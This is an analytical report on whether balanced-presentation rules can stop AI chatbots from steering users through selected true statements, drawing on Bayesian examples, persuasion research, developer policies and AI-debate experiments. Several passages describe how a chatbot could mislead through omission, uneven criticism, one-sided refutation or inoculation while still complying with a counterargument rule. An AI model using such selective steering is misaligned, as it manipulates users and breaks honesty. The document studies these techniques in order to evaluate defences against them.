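# Balanced-presentation rules for AI systems as a remedy for misleading selections of true information

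## How a selection of true statements can mislead

A balance rule requires an answer to represent more than one side of a question. Broadcasters and encyclopedia editors have long worked under such rules. The proposal to apply them to AI systems is newer, and it responds to the worry that a chatbot could push people towards a chosen conclusion without telling them anything false. In this report, "selective steering" means doing this by choosing which true statements to show, stress or leave out.

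Balanced-presentation rules come in several versions. A counterargument duty requires a speaker to include arguments against the conclusion it supports. A more demanding duty requires a steelman, an opposing view in its strongest form, which its holders would accept as theirs. Other proposals require the system to stay neutral, which can mean more than one thing. All of them concern contested questions, on which informed people still disagree about the evidence (does a higher minimum wage reduce employment?) or values (should the law allow assisted dying?).

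Newspapers also select which facts to report, and people have long complained about it. The journalist's essay *Believe Me* contrasts a slanted newspaper story, which everyone can read and object to, with a chatbot's answer, which is written afresh for each person and seen by hardly anyone else.

### Omission, emphasis, order and framing

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a painkiller works, and eight of ten trials had good results while two had bad ones. The chatbot can mislead the patient by omission, describing only the two bad trials. It can also mislead by emphasis, mentioning all ten trials but giving each bad one a paragraph, with quotations from disappointed patients, and covering the eight good ones in half a sentence near the end.

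Order is subtler. Put two true statements side by side and a reader may supply a link that neither contains. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, give the case of a police officer who was present when an attack began and whom later reports listed as dead. It is tempting to conclude that he was the first victim, though neither report settles who died first. (Their experiments concern AI agents as readers, and the agents often drew such conclusions.)

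Framing is the choice of how to describe something. "Nine patients in ten have no side effects" and "one patient in ten has side effects" describe the same result. Writers can also frame whole subjects. *Believe Me* observes that a writer can tell an entirely true story about immigration from the side of overstretched city services, and another from the side of refugees fleeing oppression.

A rule against false statements does not prevent misleading selections, because it tests statements one at a time and selection is a property of the whole set. If ten statements pass, any two of them also pass, and so do all ten in any order and however much space each one gets. A true rewording of a true statement passes as well.

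A rule against false statements could also forbid misleading overall impressions. But to judge whether an impression misleads, someone has to compare what the answer contains with what it could have contained. The broader rule would then be very like a balance rule, with the same problems of definition and checking.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the ten findings

How much damage can omission do? A little arithmetic gives an exact answer for a simple case.

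Odds are the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Evidence moves odds by multiplication. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, takes this form:

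new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

Now take the painkiller. Say that a trial comes out well two times in three if the drug works, and one time in three if it does not. A good result is then twice as probable if the drug works, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A bad result is half as probable if the drug works, so its ratio is 1/2. Let the trials be independent, meaning that once the truth about the drug is fixed, the result of one trial gives no clue to the result of another. Independence is what permits multiplying the ratios together. (Real trials often share methods, funders and mistakes, and then the multiplication exaggerates.)

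Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a drug works. Each of eight supporting findings doubles those odds and each of two opposing findings halves them, so a reader who sees all ten ends at 64 to 1 (256 × 1/4). A reader who takes a partial selection at face value would end at 256 to 1 after seeing only the supporting findings, or 1 to 4 after seeing only the opposing ones.

| What the reader sees | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
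|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| All ten findings | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Only the eight for | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Only the two against | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The speaker who shows only the two bad trials tells no lies, but leaves the reader at 20% when the full evidence supports 98%. The speaker who hides those two trials is just as selective, but leaves the reader little more than a percentage point from where the full evidence would lead. The harm depends on the combined weight of the omitted findings, which is 256 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, so one-sidedness by itself is a poor measure of harm.

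The trusting reader mistakenly treats the two bad trials as if they had turned up by chance, when the speaker picked them. Suppose the reader knew that the speaker had ten results and would show two bad ones whenever at least two existed. Ten trials will include at least two bad results about 90% of the time if the drug works, and almost always if it does not. Seeing two bad results therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so the reader should lower their estimate that the drug works only from 50% to about 47%.

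### The sceptical reader

In economics, *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a "persuasion game" in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may report or conceal any of the data, or be as vague as he likes, but he may not misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can verify a demonstration or because there are truth-in-advertising laws. The rule against falsehood is perfectly enforced, so he can try to influence the buyer only by choosing what to disclose and how precisely.

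Milgrom shows that under certain conditions a salesman cannot profit from disclosing only the good news. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose furnaces come in five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3. A seller with a grade 5 furnace can get a better price by showing its certificate, so he does. The remaining silent sellers have grades 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so sellers with grades 3 and 4 gain by disclosing too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with grade 2 also disclose. Buyers can then infer that any seller who stays silent has a grade 1 furnace. Economists call this process unravelling.

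The same reasoning can keep the patient with the painkiller from being misled. If the patient knows that ten trials exist, that the speaker has all ten results, and that the speaker wants the drug to look bad and would have shown every bad result, the patient can infer that the eight missing trials went well. The patient then multiplies the evidence from all ten trials and gets 64 to 1, the same result as if the speaker had hidden nothing.

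Milgrom's result is a serious reply to the worry about selective steering. If it held for chatbots, honest statements and discerning readers would be enough, without a balance rule. But it requires communication to be costless and the buyer to be able to detect withholding, which a chatbot's user can rarely do.

A patient who asks about a painkiller usually does not know how many trials there have been, so they will not notice if an answer leaves some out. A useful answer to a one-line question also has to be short, which means omitting nearly all the relevant facts about the drug. Most omissions are innocent, so misleading ones are hard to spot.

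Silence can also come from ignorance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is bad can stay quiet and be mistaken for one whose test was inconclusive. If half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive regardless of quality, a buyer who meets silence should put the chance of a good product at one in six. If every test were conclusive, that chance would be zero. The unravelling is therefore incomplete, and some information always stays hidden. Similarly, a chatbot may not mention a trial because the trial was absent from its training text, and the user cannot tell whether that is the reason.

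To correct for a slanted selection of facts, a reader has to know which way the speaker leans. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart of lifetime costs that favours one model. His interest is obvious, so the customer knows to wonder about the other charts. A chatbot's slant may run either way and may differ from subject to subject, so the reader may not know which way to correct.

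Finally, people are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a disclosure game in the laboratory, some as senders with private information and some as receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a fairly sound strategy. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, because someone who receives a slanted answer about a painkiller or a tax reform seldom finds out later what it left out.

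Users can partly correct some misleading selections with little effort by asking a chatbot for the other side or putting the same question to a rival system. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) studied firms and campaigns that choose what to reveal according to what they know about each listener. Their conclusions depend on how much senders compete and whether listeners are wary. They also show that both parties can gain from selective disclosure, so not every omission should be treated as an offence. Still, a user has to suspect a gap before asking about it, and if they ask the same chatbot, the same selection process produces the second answer.

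### How far facts from an AI move people

The arithmetic shows how selection could mislead an idealised reader. Experiments with real readers suggest that AI systems persuade mainly through facts, or at least claims that look like facts.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence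 moved it by 10.60 points, the most of any strategy. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two well-regarded persuasion techniques, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a language model, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them accurate. The share tended to fall where persuasion rose. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, it dropped from 78% to 62% when the model was told to concentrate on information. However, the researchers found no sign, across all their conditions, that inaccurate claims added persuasive force once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model outright to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive,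 though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If this is right, a perfect truth filter would affect a persuasive chatbot mainly by reducing the number of claims it could make.

A second study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, examined elections rather than issues. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale two months before the 2024 election, while one arguing for Donald Trump shifted likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations lasted just three rounds of messages, and that about a third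 of the effect remained a month later.

Lin and colleagues also prevented the chatbot from using facts, and Waldron reports that it became far less persuasive. This is better evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot used facts. David Rand, a senior author, connected the finding to selection in Waldron's article: "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

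According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They had the same warning as Milgrom's sceptical buyer, but their opinions still shifted. A shift in opinion is not in itself a mistake, since even a perfectly rational sceptic can learn from an advocate's facts, but the warning did not cancel the AI's effect.

More recent evidence on volume comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set AI systems against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours each preparing. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. After the researchers coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, its lead was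 4.1 points. That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up. If people can't notice false claims, they seem unlikely to notice when true ones have been left out.

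When the same researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. How reassuring this is depends on how often people return to the chatbot, and nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations.

The chatbots in these experiments were both one-sided and partly inaccurate, and nobody compared a one-sided set of true claims with an equally long balanced set of true claims. The experiments therefore do not measure the effect of selective steering on its own. Tests with language models as the audience do not measure it either, though *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found that one-sided arguments shift the models' answers too. The human experiments do establish that a stream of factual claims in one direction shifts people's views, and falsehood does not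 appear to be the cause. It would be surprising if carefully chosen true claims had no such effect.

### What the remedy has to assume

Suppose, then, that selective steering is possible and that neither truth rules nor sceptical readers reliably stop it. It does not follow that a balance rule would. The case for one needs four premises:

1. Balance can be defined, at least well enough to say of a given answer whether it is balanced.
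2. Balanced answers steer people less than one-sided answers do.
3. Balance does not mislead people in some way of its own.
4. Somebody can check whether an AI system complies.

Rules requiring balanced presentation seem plausible at first but are hard to apply. Suppose ten trials have tested a painkiller, eight with good results and two with bad. A balanced answer might report all ten trials or two of each kind, which would give readers very different pictures of the evidence. Requiring a speaker who favours the two bad trials to mention a good one would help only if the speaker gave the good one some weight. A reader who sees both sides might also conclude that experts are split when they are not. To catch an omission, an inspector would need to know that there were ten trials, and for most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody has compiled a list of the relevant evidence.

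## Requiring counterarguments and the strongest opposing case

People who want chatbots to give counterarguments may have any of three different duties in mind.

A mention duty requires the speaker to include a counterargument, however weak. A strongest-argument duty requires the speaker to include the best counterargument available. A steelman duty requires the speaker to present the whole opposing view in its strongest form.

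Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should allow assisted dying, and the chatbot argues that it should. It could satisfy a mention duty by adding that the change would create paperwork for hospitals. A strongest-argument duty would push it towards a weightier objection, such as the risk that relatives or medical bills will pressure ill people to die. That objection might still fail a steelman duty, because many opponents think it wrong to end an innocent person's life even if the person consents, and they would say that an answer about pressure and safeguards had missed their point.

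### Mill's argument and Caplan's test

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for hearing the other side: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill argued that someone who cannot answer the opposing reasons, or does not even know what they are, has no ground for preferring either opinion.

Mill also thought it mattered who presents opposing arguments. He wanted people to hear them from believers doing their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who would put the arguments in their own words and add refutations. Where an important truth has no opponents, he would settle for the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A chatbot that gives the case against its own conclusion is in the position of Mill's teachers, or at best of his devil's advocate.

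His argument is about what it takes to hold an opinion responsibly. It does not show that every answer should include the opposing case. A patient who asks about a painkiller, for example, mostly wants to know whether to take it. The argument fits best when a person is forming a view on a contested question and will vote or campaign on it.

In a 2011 blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test whether someone can state an opposing view properly. A machine passes the original Turing test if people who question it by text cannot tell it from a human. In Caplan's version, a person answers questions as though they held an ideology they reject, while real believers try to spot the impostor. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to take the test himself. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them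 for an hour and then vote on who was faking.

Caplan's test gives the steelman duty a procedure for deciding whether a speaker has complied, which the other two duties lack. But it tests whether a statement resembles what believers say, and a typical statement of a view is often a poor one. An impostor might pass by repeating slogans. The best version of an argument may exist only in a philosophy journal, and ordinary believers might not recognise it. A steelman has to be both strong and acceptable to people who hold the view, and sometimes no single statement meets both requirements.

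People who hold a view also disagree among themselves, so someone has to choose which of them sit on the panel. Opponents of assisted dying include Catholic bishops and secular disability campaigners, and a statement that satisfies one group may leave out what matters most to the other.

### Strongest by whose standard?

The duty to present the strongest opposing argument has a worse version of this problem, because no one is assigned to judge which argument is strongest. If a speaker argues that the painkiller from the previous section, which had eight good trials and two bad ones, doesn't work, someone still has to decide what the strongest argument is that it does.

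If a rule requires the "strongest" opposing argument without defining the word, a speaker can comply in any of three ways. If strength means evidential weight, the strongest argument is the one with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the combined record of the eight good trials. If strength means power to persuade, it might be a moving story from one patient whose pain went away. If the speaker may use its own judgement, it can sincerely choose an argument that it finds respectable and can easily answer.

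Evidential weight helps little on questions of value. We can't use a trial to work out how much more probable a finding would be if assisted dying were wrong than if it weren't. The most natural judges of how well someone has stated a moral view are therefore the people who hold it, so a duty to present the strongest argument tends to become a duty to steelman.

### What the developers have committed themselves to

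Two large AI developers have published commitments on opposing views, and they differ in when the commitments apply.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists ideal behaviours for Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude should provide the best case for most viewpoints "if asked to do so", and it should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". When users do not ask, Claude has a looser commitment to err on the side of balanced information on political questions and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The list covers Anthropic's own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own views, within the company's usage policy.

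In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic still wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that their holders would recognise and endorse. Anthropic also treats false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing as deception, which addresses the problem of selective steering much more directly than a promise to supply arguments on request.

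In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI says that the assistant should by default give the best arguments on every side of a question. The space for each position should depend on its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also tells the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

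How widely a position is accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it. A folk remedy, for example, may have millions of believers and no good trials. For plainly factual questions, such as whether the remedy works, OpenAI tells the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. This leaves open how to weigh acceptance against evidence on a question that mixes facts with values, such as a tax reform.

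OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with teenage users, false premises in users' questions, and how the assistant describes its own capabilities. Neither summary mentions changes to the passages on objectivity, though both refer to small unlisted edits.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows how far a compliant answer can fall short of a steelman. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should increase. The model answer gives one paragraph to the case in favour (revenue for public services, and the greater ability of the rich to pay) and another to the case against (less investment, slower growth, capital flight). The answer is sensible, but a libertarian on Caplan's panel would notice at once that it omits a moral objection. Some opponents of higher taxes think people have a right to keep what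 they earn, and would think so even if the tax did no economic damage.

OpenAI wants the assistant to answer directly, without presenting both sides, when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should just say yes. Someone therefore has to decide that a question is contested before any of the duties apply.

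*SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do. In Anthropic's own test, the model that acknowledged opposing views most often did so in only 46% of its answers.

### When the user asks for one side

Under OpenAI's rules, if a student asks for an essay arguing that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should write it. Refusing because height limits make housing scarcer counts as a violation. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, the assistant should argue for taxes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the same exception for requests for one-sided answers. It defines "asymmetric coverage" as a form of bias in which a model emphasises one legitimate perspective or omits others, unless the user asked for a single-sided explanation.

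The exception for persuasive essays makes sense for the person who asks. They chose the conclusion and know the essay will be one-sided, so nobody is steering them. Requiring a counterargument in every persuasive essay would inconvenience debating societies and have little benefit, since anyone who wanted a one-sided essay could delete the counterargument.

It does not protect people who later read the essay. A campaigner can ask for two hundred one-sided letters to voters, who never see the request. This is a gap, but the campaigner is the one trying to influence the voters, and rules about political advertising apply to campaigners more directly than rules about chatbots do.

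Instructions from a business are more worrying. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the compliant reply is no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but says it generally gives developers broad latitude to give such instructions. It is stricter where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT, where the assistant must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

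On products that other companies build, the duty to present the opposing case can lapse precisely when someone has an aim that the user cannot see. A better rule would distinguish between a user who waives the opposing case and a company that waives it for the user. At the least, the company should have to tell the user that it has done so.

### Complying with the rule and misleading anyway

The earlier painkiller example shows how much protection a mention duty gives when it applies. The speaker wants a patient to think that the painkiller doesn't work. The patient starts at even odds, and each trial doubles or halves them. Under a mention duty the speaker can no longer show only the two bad trials, so it adds one good one.

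| What the answer includes | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two bad trials | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Two bad trials and one good | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Two bad trials and two good | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two bad trials and four good | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All ten trials | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The speaker has complied with the rule, but a trusting reader ends up 33% confident when the full evidence supports 98%. The rule has narrowed the gap from 78 points to 65. It may also have made the answer look fairer, because the reader can see that the speaker mentioned evidence on both sides.

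A strongest-argument duty does no better if each trial counts as a separate argument. All eight good trials have the same likelihood ratio, so they are equally strong, and the speaker again needs to mention only one. If a summary also counts as an argument, the single sentence "Eight of the ten trials had good results" qualifies, and it brings the reader's confidence to 98%. The duty's effect therefore depends on how the rule divides evidence into arguments, and there is no natural unit for doing so.

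The steelman duty handles this situation better than the others do because it requires the speaker to present the whole case. A supporter of the drug would reject a statement of their case that omitted seven of the eight good trials, and would point to the overall record.

This works only if the supporters know about the trials. If a company has left seven of them unpublished, the supporters may accept a version of their view that mentions only one. They can confirm that a statement describes what they believe, but they are no better than anyone else at noticing that it omits evidence they have never seen.

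OpenAI's honesty rules define a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The seven missing trials would certainly change it, so the answer with two bad trials and one good one breaks this rule even though it satisfies a mention duty. The test rightly depends on how the omission affects the reader's beliefs. But it covers only deliberate withholding, explicit instructions can override it, and applying it requires knowing what the speaker left out.

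### Stating the opposing case in order to knock it down

A speaker can also present the opposing evidence in full and then criticize it. This is legitimate in itself, since some arguments are bad and readers benefit from knowing why. But a speaker can select true criticisms just as it selects findings.

Suppose all ten painkiller trials were small and short. A speaker reports all ten but mentions this flaw only in the eight favorable ones. The reader therefore cuts the likelihood ratio of each favorable trial from 2 to 1.1 and leaves the two unfavorable trials at full weight. The eight favorable trials together multiply the odds that the painkiller works by about 2.1, and the two unfavorable trials divide them by 4. A reader who started at even odds ends at a probability of about 35%.

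When the criticism is applied to all ten trials, each good trial multiplies the odds by 1.1 and each bad one divides them by 1.1. The odds end up at about 1.8 to 1, which puts the reader's estimate at 64%. The speaker in the first case mentioned every trial and said nothing false, yet left the reader's estimate 29 points too low.

A rule against this would have to require equal scrutiny as well as equal mention. If the speaker raises a flaw in one side's evidence, it would have to say whether the other side's evidence has the same flaw. This is demanding, though scientists who review a body of research routinely try to do it.

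For an experiment in *TruthBot* on manipulative chatbots, Chandler instructed the manipulative model to emphasise the most convincing evidence for its side and to address counterarguments by explaining why they were less convincing. A model that follows those instructions easily satisfies a rule that only requires it to mention counterarguments.

### Two-sided messages and persuasion

Communication researchers have studied these techniques for decades, mostly because advertisers and campaigners wanted to know whether it helps to mention the other side. The researchers distinguish between one-sided messages, two-sided messages that mention opposing arguments without answering them, and two-sided messages that also refute them.

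Mike Allen published a meta-analysis of the experiments in 1991, and Daniel O'Keefe published another in 1999 covering around a hundred studies. Both found that messages that raise opposing arguments persuade people somewhat more than one-sided messages if they refute those arguments, and somewhat less if they don't. O'Keefe found an exception in consumer advertising, where mentioning a drawback without answering it made little difference to persuasion and made the advertiser more credible.

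The effects are small, with average correlations below 0.1 in either direction. Still, they are a problem for using a duty to mention counterarguments to protect readers. Such a duty leaves the speaker free to refute whatever it mentions, and speakers who do so become more persuasive on average. A chatbot developer who wanted to steer people and knew O'Keefe's findings would therefore have a reason to include counterarguments even without the duty.

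Refutation may also affect how readers respond to arguments they meet later. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire showed people weakened attacks on beliefs they had never questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, together with refutations of those attacks. When they later met a stronger attack, they resisted it better than people who had read only supporting arguments. McGuire called this inoculation, and it worked even against arguments that the earlier message had not mentioned. Public-health campaigners now use the technique against misinformation. A chatbot could presumably use it just as effectively to make people resist a good argument, by first giving them weak versions of it.

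This research measures how much messages persuade people, and provides little evidence about whether their beliefs become more accurate. A refutation that persuades because it is correct would be a success for any balance rule. So the meta-analyses show only that mentioning the other side is no sign that a speaker has stopped trying to persuade, and not that refuting the other side misleads people.

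### Readers who weigh mixed evidence unevenly

Readers' own opinions affect how they judge even a fair answer. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which method went with which result, so a given method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others.

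Students rated whichever study agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. Although everyone read the same balanced pair of studies, supporters and opponents both said afterward that their original views had grown stronger.

A reader who finds fault with an unwelcome study moves its likelihood ratio towards 1. A patient who distrusts drug companies might give each good painkiller trial a ratio of 1.1 and each bad one a ratio of 0.5, and would then end at 35% after a complete and honest answer. The one-sided criticism in the previous example had the same result, but here the reader supplied the criticism.

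The more alarming finding from 1979, polarisation, has not held up well. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) again found that people rated evidence more highly when it supported their views, but polarisation appeared mainly when people were asked how their views had changed. Comparisons of their attitudes before and after reading showed much less of it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) then ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found that supporters and opponents both tended to shift slightly toward the evidence they read, and they found no general backlash.

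Balanced evidence probably doesn't generally make people more extreme, though readers still judge unwelcome findings more harshly. Some of that harshness is reasonable, because a study that contradicts much of what you already know is fairly likely to contain a mistake.

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found a partial remedy for this bias in 1984. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little, but the bias largely disappeared when they were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite result. A chatbot could put that question to a reader in one sentence after presenting mixed evidence, though none of the three duties requires it.

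### Giving the other side its own advocate

Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them. AI researchers have tried something similar by having two models argue against each other in front of a judge. The researchers were mostly interested in how humans could supervise systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors, but the set-up also tests a remedy for misleading selections of true information, because each model has an incentive to bring up what the other leaves out.

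In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an influential early experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story they could not read. In debates, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers, and a program confirmed which of their quotations came from the text. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges got 88% of questions right after debates, against 60% with no help from a model, and debate also beat consultancy. The models are now long out of date, and a reader could look up the answers in the stories, which is rarely possible in political disputes.

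In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with help from either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser. Judgements were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained as much as 15 points, while sceptics, who started out further from the evidence, gained about 5. This difference fits the research on biased reading.

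Both studies compared two opposed advocates with a single advocate, who sometimes argued for the false answer. When there were two, one always argued for the true answer. The results are good evidence that an opponent helps, but they do not show that a single model would help as much by stating both cases itself.

There is a theoretical reason to think it wouldn't. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) models two debaters who address an audience in turn. The audience does not know the truth about some issue, and each member supports one debater or the other depending on what they come to believe. The first debater chooses how much to reveal. In a constructive debate, the second can only add information. In a toxic debate, the second can only obscure what the first revealed, for instance with contempt or a scandalous distraction that makes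 the audience discount it.

When one debater's gain is always the other's loss, the audience learns the whole truth in a constructive debate, where either side can disclose everything on its own. Neither side will accept an outcome worse for it than full disclosure, and any outcome better for one side is worse for the other, so neither can gain by hiding information. In a toxic debate, either side can obscure everything on its own, and the same reasoning implies that the audience learns nothing. These results hold whatever the audience believed at the start.

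In the painkiller case, the drug's advocate would present the other six or seven good trials. The advocate would do this to win, so no rule has to require fairness.

A single chatbot required to include counterarguments lacks this pressure, because nobody in the conversation gains by revealing what it left out. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also show that a constructive debate can end with nothing revealed only if both sides prefer that outcome to every other. That could happen with two AI debaters from the same company if the question concerned the company's own failings, since neither might have any reason to raise them.

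The model generously assumes that either debater can reveal the truth and that the audience draws the correct conclusion from whatever it hears. Real debates also mix informative arguments with ones that obscure. Pointing out that eight trials were small is informative, while saying that only fools trust drug companies mostly obscures, and a lot of political argument is somewhere in between. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call regulating toxic argument "a scary proposition", since somebody would have to decide what counted as toxic.

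Chandler's experiment paired a manipulative model with a second model, TruthBot, which had instructions to give the strongest evidence from all perspectives, say where expert consensus lies, and mention important evidence that people might overlook. Across 15 propositions, from vaccine safety to rent control, the manipulative model alone moved users an average of 19 to 27 points on a 100-point scale away from the position that Chandler took the evidence to support. With TruthBot present, the shift was 30% to 71% smaller in five of six set-ups, and in the sixth, users moved towards the supported position.

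The users were themselves language models, so this is weak evidence about people. The results also varied widely by topic. In one set-up, TruthBot turned a 29-point shift against water fluoridation into a 20-point shift in favour, but barely changed a 34-point shift towards the belief that 5G masts damage health. Chandler suggests that TruthBot works best where there is a clear scientific consensus, but the 5G result doesn't fit that explanation. On economic sanctions, even a model instructed to be helpful and balanced moved users 24 points in what Chandler counted as the wrong direction, which raises doubts about which answers were counted as correct on the policy questions.

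### Warning readers instead

Balance rules try to repair the answer. A rival remedy leaves the answer alone and warns the reader.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning, a few sentences long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively to emphasise one side of an issue. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. A control group did the same without the warning.

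In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. The work has not yet been peer reviewed. The second experiment was also much less precise than the first, and in that experiment alone, the effect of the general warning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

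In the election experiments described earlier, people who knew an AI would try to persuade them still changed their minds. Orchinik and Rand's result is compatible with that, since their warning removed only about half of the effect.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the two warnings, although knowing the direction should, in theory, make it much easier to correct for the slant. Participants may have worked out the direction themselves within a message or two, because the model argued openly for one side. The extra information might matter more with a chatbot whose slant is harder to detect.

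A warning is attractive as a policy because it needs no definition of balance and nobody has to check what an answer left out. But it applies equally to balanced and misleading answers. If a warning halved every change of opinion, a patient who saw only the two bad painkiller trials would end up at 35% confidence instead of 20%, which is 15 points more accurate. However, a patient who saw all ten trials, honestly reported, would end up at 74% instead of 98%, which is 24 points less accurate.

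It is unknown whether real warnings do this. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning did not make them dismiss chatbots altogether. But every conversation in their experiments was an attempt to persuade. An experiment could answer the question by giving people the same warning and then having them talk to a model that describes the evidence fairly. Orchinik and Rand also call for research on how to limit manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

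### Which duty is worth having

Requiring a speaker to mention counterarguments is, by itself, nearly useless against one who wants to steer the audience. It moved the reader in the painkiller example from 20% to 33%. It also lets the speaker refute the counterarguments it mentions, which, on O'Keefe's evidence, can make the speaker more persuasive than before. The requirement helps more when nobody is trying to steer the audience and the chatbot has omitted the other side by oversight.

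A duty to present the strongest argument becomes useful once it includes a standard for judging strength. For factual questions, that standard should be the weight of evidence, and a summary of all the evidence should count as an argument. A speaker would then have to report all eight good trials out of ten, not just its favourite.

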